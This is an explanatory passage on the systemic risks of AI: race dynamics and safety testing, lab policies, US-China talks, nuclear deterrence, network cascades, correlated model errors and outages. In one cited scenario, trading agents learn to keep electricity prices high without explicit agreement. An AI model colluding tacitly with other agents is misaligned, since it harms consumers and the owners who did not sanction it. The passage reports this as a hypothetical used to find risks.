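When the danger is 10 per cent, each competitor does better by cutting, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, cutting yields 80 and testing yields 50; if the rival cuts, cutting yields 35 and testing yields −10. Both therefore cut and get 35, though they would each have got 50 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

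When the danger is 30 per cent, a developer whose rival tests should test too, because its expected payoff is 50 if it tests and 40 if it cuts testing. If the rival cuts testing, the developer should still do the same, because it would suffer from a disaster either way and cutting gives it a chance of the prize. This is a *stag hunt*, in which each side is willing to be careful only if it expects the other to be. With these payoffs, the situation becomes a stag hunt when the danger passes 25 per cent. If a disaster were nine times as bad as the prize is good, that threshold would be 5 per cent.

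*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to the choice between building superintelligence and not building it. It argues that if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. It notes that two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have given estimates of 10 per cent or more. A treaty would then need to convince each side that the other was complying, but neither would want to cheat. The argument's weakness is that it requires both sides to believe the danger is that high. A government that puts the chance at 1 per cent still faces a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival that knows this has no reason to trust it.

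Other changes remove the pressure to cut testing. In the 10 per cent case, a penalty of 50 for cutting makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 40, testing is better only if each developer expects the other to test. If cutting raises a developer's chance of winning only from 50 to 55 per cent, testing is better whatever the rival does, even without a penalty.

Repeating the choice can also encourage restraint. Suppose the developers face it with every new model, and each would respond to a single cut by the other by cutting on every later model. A developer that cuts gains 30 now but loses 15 on each later model, so it does at least as well by holding back if it expects two or more further rounds on average. This works only if each developer can see what the other did and winning one race doesn't end the competition.

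### Later models and an experiment

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the calculating teams with a population of developers who copy whoever is doing well. Developers need many steps to reach the prize. Those who ignore safety move faster by a factor *s* (not the same *s* as above), but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

If all developers rush, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only 1 − *p* of the time. When the prize is close and large, rushing is therefore worse for the group if *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or equivalently if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But careful behaviour spreads only if *p* is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a developer who rushes also takes the whole prize from any careful rival it meets.

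For developers who move 1.5 times as fast without precautions, those thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would gain from care. Above 78 per cent, the danger makes developers careful. Han and colleagues find that below 33 per cent, rushing benefits the group, so safety rules would do harm. This finding counts only the developers' gains and losses. It holds even when competitors share the damage, but people outside the race could still have reason to want the rules.

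*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI, because it would suffer from a catastrophe caused by any firm and so gains nothing by dropping out. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore help when there are many firms but do harm when there are few.

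Experiments on people are rarer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and had them choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one. It also earned more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. The player who moved furthest won a prize of 100. But the winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

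The researchers had predicted that people would take fewer risks at 90 per cent than at 60, and that cautious people would play more safely. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants in the analysis and found that, in a level race, someone who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round.

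The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to play less safely, but in the full analyses this link was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's opening move, and then barely (p = 0.048). Every participant also had a rival, as the researchers note, so the experiment cannot show that people with a competitor take more risks than people without one, which is the claim that matters most for AI.

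Running such races with AI agents instead of people is cheaper but has not yet produced many firm conclusions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) used language models as the competitors. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and adding a third, fourth or fifth competitor had no consistent effect across models.

### What laboratories and governments have done

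The clearest evidence that competition affects safety decisions comes from the companies' own rules. In a 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

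Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its equivalent policy. In the earlier version, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever others did, and to pausing development if it could not. According to Semafor, an executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

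An appendix makes some of Anthropic's promises depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. A player in a stag hunt would make the same kind of promises. They don't cover the case that worries people most, a close race with a careless rival, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

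The appendix may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which is the policy's standard for a highly capable model. Anthropic based that judgement on the models it expected to build. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold.

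Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing releases is a smaller step than stopping development, but it is still more than one would expect if competition made it impossible for a company to slow down first.

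There is less evidence about testing time. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. Pressure from rivals could explain this, but so could the automation OpenAI was introducing into its tests.

The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two countries' presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at their September meeting, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs.

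Companies have written safety rules that take account of what rivals do, and an executive has given competition as a reason for weakening such a rule. Governments openly treat AI as a contest. It is reasonable to infer that competition shortened tests, and to infer further that shorter tests led to accidents, misuse or a greater risk of war. To confirm these inferences, researchers would need records of how long each developer tested each model, what it found and why it stopped.

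### Better detection and a nuclear first strike

Nuclear deterrence shows how rivalry over AI could lead to war even if no AI system malfunctions or is misused. A country that can strike back after an attack gives its enemies a reason not to attack. It protects its missiles by keeping them in hardened sites, such as underground silos, or by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers.

AI could make hidden weapons easier to find by combining data from satellites, underwater sensors and intercepted signals. Even if such a system works perfectly and its owner wants it only for defence, a rival has to wonder whether its own weapons would survive a first strike. In a crisis, the rival may use them before it loses them. The owner can foresee this and so has a reason to strike even earlier.

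*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers illustrative payoffs that can show the effect. Peace is worth 0 to each side. A country that strikes first gets −2 because the enemy retaliates, a country that is struck while holding back gets −5, and each gets −4 if both strike. With these payoffs, a country should attack only if it thinks the other is more than 67 per cent likely to attack. If better detection weakened retaliation, so that striking first gave −0.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, this threshold would drop to 33 per cent. Each government would then need much less suspicion to start a war, even though neither had become more aggressive.

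To find enough weapons, AI would have to be very reliable at locating each one. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the enemy has a 90 per cent chance of locating each, independently of the others. The enemy would find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding them all, it would need a 99 per cent chance of locating each one. It would then have to destroy them at nearly the same moment, and one surviving submarine could still devastate many cities. The defender can also use decoys and quieter vessels, and can use AI to work out where to hide.

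Assuming independence may be too optimistic, though. A new sensor that reveals one submarine of a certain type may reveal all of them, and a government that only suspects such a breakthrough may act as if it were real. Kilian notes that analysts had this worry about remote sensing well before recent advances in AI, and that trust can also suffer if a country thinks a rival has automated its strategic weapons.

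Specialists have not settled whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, examines this question. It also considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before anyone has such a system. That ambiguity alone could weaken deterrence, because a country may fear a disarming strike if it cannot rule one out, even though a reliable strike looks very difficult.

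### Does one actor's restraint change anything?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations, one agent's better behaviour would barely change the risk. Whether this is true depends heavily on how many others can take that agent's place. The Armstrong model can be used to quantify this effect.

Suppose there are two teams, with *µ* and *e* both 1, and one publicly binds itself to complete precautions before the race. The other team then does best by raising its own precautions from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can take more care against a slower rival. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. If the other team stayed at 0.5, it would win seven races in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall only to 44 per cent.

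The team that made the promise also gains, because its chance of winning with a safe system rises from 25 to 33 per cent. It could gain still more by secretly breaking the promise, so the promise works only if the other team can see that it will be kept.

With five teams, a team that takes complete precautions almost never wins. The other four behave much as they would in a four-team race, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to about 75 per cent. The claim that one actor's caution does little to reduce the risk therefore holds quite well for five close competitors but fails badly for two.

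Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors similarly concluded from their own model that if one firm can convincingly promise to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe.

This conflicts with the reasoning in Anthropic's policy, in which a developer that pauses alone simply falls behind. The disagreement is partly factual. If only two or three companies can build the most capable systems, and watch one another closely, a pause by one relieves the pressure on the others. But if several other companies are a few months behind, they will take its place. A company that stops selling its best models may also lose the money it needs to keep up with the leaders, which the two-team calculation leaves out.

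Anthropic's pause tests these views. If its competitors delay releases or adopt similar conditions, restraint by one company will have mattered. If they use the time to take its customers, the one-actor claim will look stronger. Even then, researchers would need to know what the competitors had planned to do anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, combines such voluntary steps with proposals for legislation, so he is not relying on rivals to follow.

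### Competing on safety, and talking about a race

Competition can also reward safety. A hospital or a bank may pay more for a system that has passed demanding tests, and a developer with a dangerous product may lose its customers to a safer one. In the two-developer example, this premium has the same effect as the penalty for cutting corners. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on models of this kind, criticises most of them for assuming a winner-takes-all arms race. It points to arrangements that favour cooperation, such as shared safety benchmarks, joint testing by several laboratories and a proposed "windfall clause" under which a company would share extraordinary profits widely.

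However, customers can reward only the safety they can see, and they care most about harm to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its clients' data, but it has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a weapon. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce everyday faults than catastrophic ones, unless the law holds developers responsible for both.

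Another objection is that people who talk about a race help to create it. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier warnings that the rhetoric of an AI race could undermine cooperation. The two-developer example shows when this could happen. At a 30 per cent danger, a developer should test only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cut is below about 22 per cent. A minister or investor who persuades it that the chance is 40 per cent can lead both developers to cut when both would otherwise have tested. At a 10 per cent danger, such talk makes no difference, because both will cut anyway.

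The objection applies to warnings about a race as well as to calls to win one. But if the pressure is real, keeping quiet about it would not help. Publishing evidence of what rivals are doing would be more useful, so that nobody has to guess from speeches. However, Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason to share information about precautions before information about capabilities.

### Agreements between rivals

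If restraint by one actor is not enough, several have to change together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said this requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish those who cross them. They cited the Montreal Protocol as proof that states can sometimes coordinate this way.

Governments signed that treaty in 1987, agreeing to cut production of the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. Richer countries later paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply. In terms of the two-developer example, governments changed the payoffs as well as agreeing to restraint.

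The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that rivals can solve a collective problem, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so for AI, partly because the conditions were easier. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes instead. Officials could count the tonnes produced and shipped, and no country gave up a military advantage by phasing the chemicals out. AI has no obvious substitute, its most important improvements may be invisible from outside, and governments want it for their armed forces.

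The closest thing to a test is the diplomacy between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the statements both sides issued after a three-day summit in Washington in September. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

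| Subject | Form the agreement took |
|---|---|
| A channel for AI-related incidents | Written statements, 26 September |
| A dialogue on AI, planned for November | Written statement, 26 September |
| Better crisis communication between the armed forces | Written promise to sign a memorandum, 26 September |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Announced in Shenzhen, 19 November, without details |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview, 20 November |

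The evidence for the last of these is Bessent's spoken account, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The shared vocabulary is also loose. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). BigGo Finance reports that they discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without discussing a definition.

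Judged by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list, the talks have begun to identify a shared problem, but they have not established limits for either side, a way to verify compliance or a penalty for violations. The incident channel does not slow the development of AI, but it could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, for example if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks without orders.

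A promise to keep humans involved would reduce the danger that a faulty system starts a war by itself, but it would not remove the danger from better detection. A president who believed the enemy had found the country's submarines could still personally order a first strike after careful thought.

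## Shared systems and sudden cascades

Competition can raise several risks together over months or years. When one system can't work without another, a failure in the second can stop the first within minutes. A failure that spreads from part to part or from system to system is called a *cascade*. Electricity grids provide some of the best-documented examples.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

At 03:01 on 28 September 2003, a high-voltage line in Switzerland, running at about 86 per cent of its maximum, sagged too close to a tree. Current jumped across the gap, and the line switched off. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), published by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes how the load moved at once to neighbouring lines. One of them, also in Switzerland, rose to about 110 per cent of its normal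 capacity, which it could carry for about 15 minutes before the heat made it sag as well.

Operators tried to switch the first line back on, but a protective device blocked them because the heavy flow through the other lines had put the first line's two ends too far out of step. The Swiss operators did not know how little time they had. Ten minutes after the failure, the Swiss coordinators telephoned the Italian operator and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. The cut took another ten minutes and was not enough. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water into storage reservoirs, and UCTE thought the right response would have been to switch off pumps near the border.

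At 03:25 the second line touched a tree and failed. Within about 12 seconds the remaining lines into Italy had switched off automatically, cutting off the imports that had been supplying a quarter of the country's electricity. Italian power stations began to shut down, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes later. The last customers waited more than 18 hours for their power to return.

There had been no storm or attack, and the grid satisfied the *N-1 rule* before the first failure. Under this rule, the loss of any single part must not endanger the rest, but the rule relies on operators to restore the safety margin in time after such a loss. UCTE also described a structural factor. Countries had linked their grids to help one another in emergencies, but the electricity market now sent large flows across borders every day, and operators ran the lines closer to their limits. The Swiss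 energy office, SFOE, called the reasons in UCTE's interim report "merely the trigger". The European Commission's research centre, JRC, found that the blackouts it reviewed followed a common pattern, in which a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other conditions to paralyse whole regions.

### Two networks that need each other

The blackout became well known outside engineering through a mathematical model. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modelled power stations that need a communication network to control them, and communication nodes that need the stations for electricity. Each station depends on exactly one communication node, which depends on that station in return. The links within each network are random.

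1. A random share of the power stations fails, and so do their partners in the communication network.
2. The power network breaks into clusters. Only the largest cluster still works, so the stations outside it fail and take their partners with them.
3. The communication network, which has different internal links, now breaks up in its own way. The nodes outside its largest cluster fail, along with their partners.
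4. The power network breaks up further, and the process continues until a round causes no new failures.

The outcome depends on the average number of links per node, *k*, and the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, *p*. Let *S* be the share of all nodes still working at the end. In a large random network, the chance that a node has no link to the working part is e^(−*kS*). A node in a single network works if it survived and has at least one such link, so

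*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)).

A node in the paired networks works only if it survived, has a link to the working part of its own network, and has a partner with a link to the working part of the other. The bracket therefore appears twice:

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))².

The pair collapses suddenly because its equation squares the bracket. When *S* is small, the bracket is roughly *kS*, so the single network's equation becomes *S* ≈ *pkS*, and even a small working part can hold together as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. For the pair, the right-hand side is roughly *pk*²*S*², which falls faster than *S* does. A small working part can't sustain itself, so the pair keeps either a large one or none. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the pair needs more than 2.4554/*k* of its nodes to survive, and that at this threshold the working part still contains 1.2564/*k* of all nodes.

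A single network with four links per node can lose 75 per cent of its nodes before its large connected part disappears, but a pair of interdependent networks can lose only about 39 per cent. At that limit, about 31 per cent of nodes still work, but if slightly more fail at the start, none will.

An earlier version of the paper, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), has formulas for each stage of the cascade. With four links per node, they give these shares of nodes still working:

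| Stage | 35% fail at the start | 40% fail at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

A single network would stop at stage 1. With an extra 5 per cent of initial failures, the pair loses the whole system instead of keeping almost half of it. The cascade on the right also slows before it speeds up. Each round from the sixth to the tenth destroys less than 2 per cent of the nodes, so an operator watching the numbers might well conclude that the worst was over.

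A single network with a few large hubs, or nodes with many links, survives random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub can fail when its poorly connected partner in the other network does. For the same average number of links per node, a more uneven distribution of links therefore makes the pair more fragile.

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed later in 2010 that weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual. A node that needs no partner requires only a link within its own network, so a small working part can survive. Suppose nodes fail at random in both networks, again with four links per node. If every node needs its partner, both networks collapse suddenly once each has lost about 22 per cent of its nodes. If only a quarter of the nodes need a partner, the working part shrinks smoothly and disappears when each network has lost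 two thirds of its nodes. The collapse changes from gradual to sudden when half the nodes need a partner.

### From the model to real systems

Buldyrev and colleagues write that during a blackout in Italy, the shutdown of power stations disabled internet nodes, which then caused more power stations to fail. They illustrated this on a map by linking each internet server to the nearest station. There is little evidence that this happened. None of the four main reasons UCTE gave for the blackout is a failure of communications. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Setola and colleagues, 2008), which Buldyrev and colleagues cite for the claim, simulated how faults in the Italian grid would affect an internet network for researchers, but not how internet failures would affect the grid.

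Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, note that communication failures reportedly slowed the repair of the Italian grid, which made the blackout longer but did not spread it to new places. Grid operators also use their own control networks rather than the public internet, and most nodes in those networks have batteries. The blackout is therefore a clear example of a cascade within one network, but a poor example of a cascade that passes back and forth between two.

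The thresholds don't transfer to real grids either, because engineers don't lay out grids at random. Korkali and colleagues used a model of the Polish grid in which 2,886 lines connect 2,383 nodes, or about 2.4 links per node. With so few links, 2.4554/*k* is more than 1, which means that two random networks would have no large working part even before anything failed.

Korkali and colleagues simulated the flow of electricity through a grid whose control centre could reduce supply or demand to relieve overloaded lines. When communication nodes never failed, adding more links between the grid and the control network made blackouts less likely. The same was true when communication nodes were more likely to fail in areas that had lost more power. Extra links did harm only when the failure of a communication node immediately shut down the local power supply, which engineers design grids to avoid.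 The percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues gives the opposite result because its links can spread failures but cannot help contain them.

Dependence between institutions is looser still. A hospital that loses its scheduling software can go back to paper for a day, and a ministry can telephone a colleague instead of consulting a model. People can also make a cascade worse, as when depositors hear that one bank is in trouble and empty their accounts at another. So the figure of 39 per cent doesn't apply to hospitals or banks. It is still true that a system may look healthy until shortly before it collapses, and that engineers who test each network separately can overestimate how much damage the two can take together.

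In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply this research to AI. In one of their examples, AI systems control the water supply that cools the data centres AI systems run on, which is the same two-way dependence as in the model. They expect AI to pose less severe risks in closed settings with few outside connections.

### AI as a shared component

Most dependence on AI is one-way. Thousands of firms may rely on one provider, which would be barely affected if any one of them failed. A fault at the provider is a common cause that can reach all of them directly, without a cascade.

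*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, distinguishes three ways many customers could suffer losses together. An outage at one provider stops everyone who uses it. The same outside event, such as the withdrawal of a widely used model, may also cause losses at separate businesses. Finally, agents belonging to different companies may cause losses by how they react to each other. This matters because an insurer can pay a few claims a month from its premiums but may not survive a thousand on one day.

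According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole British financial system, has identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and infrastructure as one way AI could create systemic risk. A single bank can't see how many others depend on its supplier, and it can't fix the problem through its own controls. The committee is describing an exposure, and its finding doesn't establish that a shared supplier has failed in this way or how likely such a failure is.

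### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from several suppliers would solve much of the problem if different companies' models failed on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

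Agreement on wrong answers can be higher in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

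The formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explains why switching suppliers may do little. Suppose one model checks another's work by judging the same false claims, and the two models wrongly accept shares *a* and *b* of them. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

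The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared error fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models' internal states, but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

If both models accept 20 per cent of false claims, the formula gives a shared error rate of 9.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2 per cent at 0.26. But if the less similar checker accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the shared error rate rises to 9.5 per cent. Halving both models' error rates to 10 per cent would reduce shared errors much more, from 9.8 to 4.2 per cent, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

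This also helps to interpret the finding that better models have more errors in common. Suppose a model and its checker each improve from getting 20 per cent of false claims wrong to 10 per cent, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. The share of false claims that both get wrong falls from 9.8 to 6.4 per cent, so the public is safer overall. Yet the checker now misses 64 per cent of the other model's errors, up from 49 per cent. An organisation that judges its checker by how seldom it objects would find this very hard to notice.

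Adding more models gives little extra protection. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. A model was counted as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but item difficulty explained only a small part of the result.

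Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The rate calculated from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3 per cent. A buyer who compares suppliers' models only in pairs could therefore underestimate how often they all fail at once. The result rests on just 17 problems, though, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

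A shared error matters most when it does harm in many places. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked people at random. But 20 perfect recruiters would all have rejected the same three quarters of applicants, so the exclusion rate alone doesn't measure the harm the models did. That depends on how many suitable applicants got no interview anywhere.

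In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that having everyone use one algorithm makes this kind of exclusion more likely. They also object to settling the question by analogy with farming, where planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest. If one algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives, using it everywhere may wrong fewer people.

### Agents that react to one another

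The models in these tests answered questions separately. But when AI agents trade, bid or negotiate, each agent's actions change the situation for the others, so a small tendency they share can grow.

In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes how trading algorithms that followed similar rules acted at the same time and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. As prices fell, programs sold or withdrew, which pushed prices down further and led other programs to do the same.

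The same paper tested agents based on language models in simulated markets. When the agents received misleading information, the markets' tracking error (how far prices strayed from the value they should have followed) was five to seven times as high as in markets with random noise alone. Two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results on test questions, but nobody yet knows whether the same effects would appear outside simulated markets.

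*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a scenario in which AI agents partly run an electricity grid. Trading agents might herd, buying and selling together until prices swing widely, or might learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. In another scenario, agents handling welfare cases gradually create an unofficial system of social scoring. These imagined cases are meant to help find risks and don't measure how likely the risks are.

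Herding can happen even when every agent does what its owner wants. Suppose 100,000 homes each have an AI agent that saves money by charging a 5-kilowatt battery whenever electricity becomes cheap. If the agents all respond to the same fall in price, demand jumps by 500 megawatts, more than the Swiss operators asked Italy to cut in 2003. The price then rises, and the agents all stop charging. Variety among the agents might not be enough to calm such a market, since the scenario study also considers cases where differing agents produce chaotic prices.

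### The outages of November 2026

When several systems fail in quick succession, people tend to suspect a link. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week in which seven large American organisations had trouble.

| Date | Organisation | Cause reported |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix introduced from the summer onwards |
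| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage of its own |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, which an official linked to security patches |

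The government and the companies maintained there was no evidence that the disruptions were linked or came from a cyberattack. A breach of an unclassified CIA system was a cyberattack, but nobody connected it to the other disruptions.

How surprising the cluster is depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they are independent and average one a week, seven or more would fall in the same week only about once in 12,000 weeks. If they average three a week, about five years in six would include such a week. News coverage makes the normal rate hard to judge, because a failed sign-in page at a hotel chain is more likely to be reported just after every flight in the country has been grounded.

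Investigators can learn more from the failures themselves. If one outage caused another, they should find a link between the two organisations, such as a service that the second bought from the first, and the timing should fit. If the outages had a common cause, investigators should find the same component or the same recent change in each organisation. Most of the causes in the table are too vague for these checks, but those with any detail point to different faults.

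The Associated Press reported one possible common cause, the rush to patch flaws that AI has found. In October, AI helped uncover serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Organisations hurried to install updates, which caused some limited outages and delays. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after the patching and that this was what happened at the NSA. Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused its outage, but it did not specify what its network fix was for.

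Patching could cause outages at many organisations around the same time without any failure spreading between them. Researchers could test this by comparing organisations that installed an urgent patch with similar ones that did not need it. If the patched group had more outages in the following days, and both groups had similar outage rates in earlier weeks, the patch would be a likely cause. Until someone makes this comparison, the NSA outage is the only one in the table with a reported link to AI, and that link is indirect.

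### Remedies and their costs

Using a variety of AI providers protects a firm much better against outages than against mistakes the providers share. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. A firm with two providers that fail independently would lose both at once for less than an hour a year. But if both rent the same data centre, and it is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the firm would lose service for nearly ten hours a year. So the firm has to ask what its providers depend on. It also has to pay for two contracts and keep its software working with both providers.

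A checker that works differently should catch more of the mistakes that language models share than another language model would. For example, a pharmacy could compare an AI's suggested dose with a fixed table of safe limits. Such checks exist only for some tasks, and people have to maintain them. A human reviewer can also check the AI's answers, but this costs more, and a reviewer who has come to rely on the AI is less independent than one who works out an answer before seeing the AI's.

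**Spare capacity** lets the surviving parts take over the load of a part that fails. Five identical power lines that share a load equally can each run at up to 80 per cent of capacity and still cope if one fails. To survive the loss of two, they must run at no more than 60 per cent. The owner pays for capacity that is idle almost all the time, and competitors without it can charge less. After the 2003 blackout, operators reduced Italy's electricity import limit significantly for off-peak hours and slightly for the daytime.

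An office that uses AI can keep spare capacity by employing people who can do the work without it. These people need regular practice, so the office has to give them some of the work even when the AI is faster.

**Circuit breakers** stop a process automatically when it passes a limit. During the flash crash, an exchange halted trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. A similar device could pause an AI agent that suddenly places far more orders than usual. The limit is hard to set, because a breaker that trips too easily interrupts legitimate work. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it comes.

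A breaker can also protect one part of a system by moving the problem to another. In 2003, automatic switches protected the lines into Italy from damage, and most of Europe kept its electricity, but Italy lost a quarter of its supply within seconds. Earlier, a protective device had kept operators from reconnecting the first Swiss line to disconnect. Designers therefore need to plan for what happens on both sides of a breaker after it trips.

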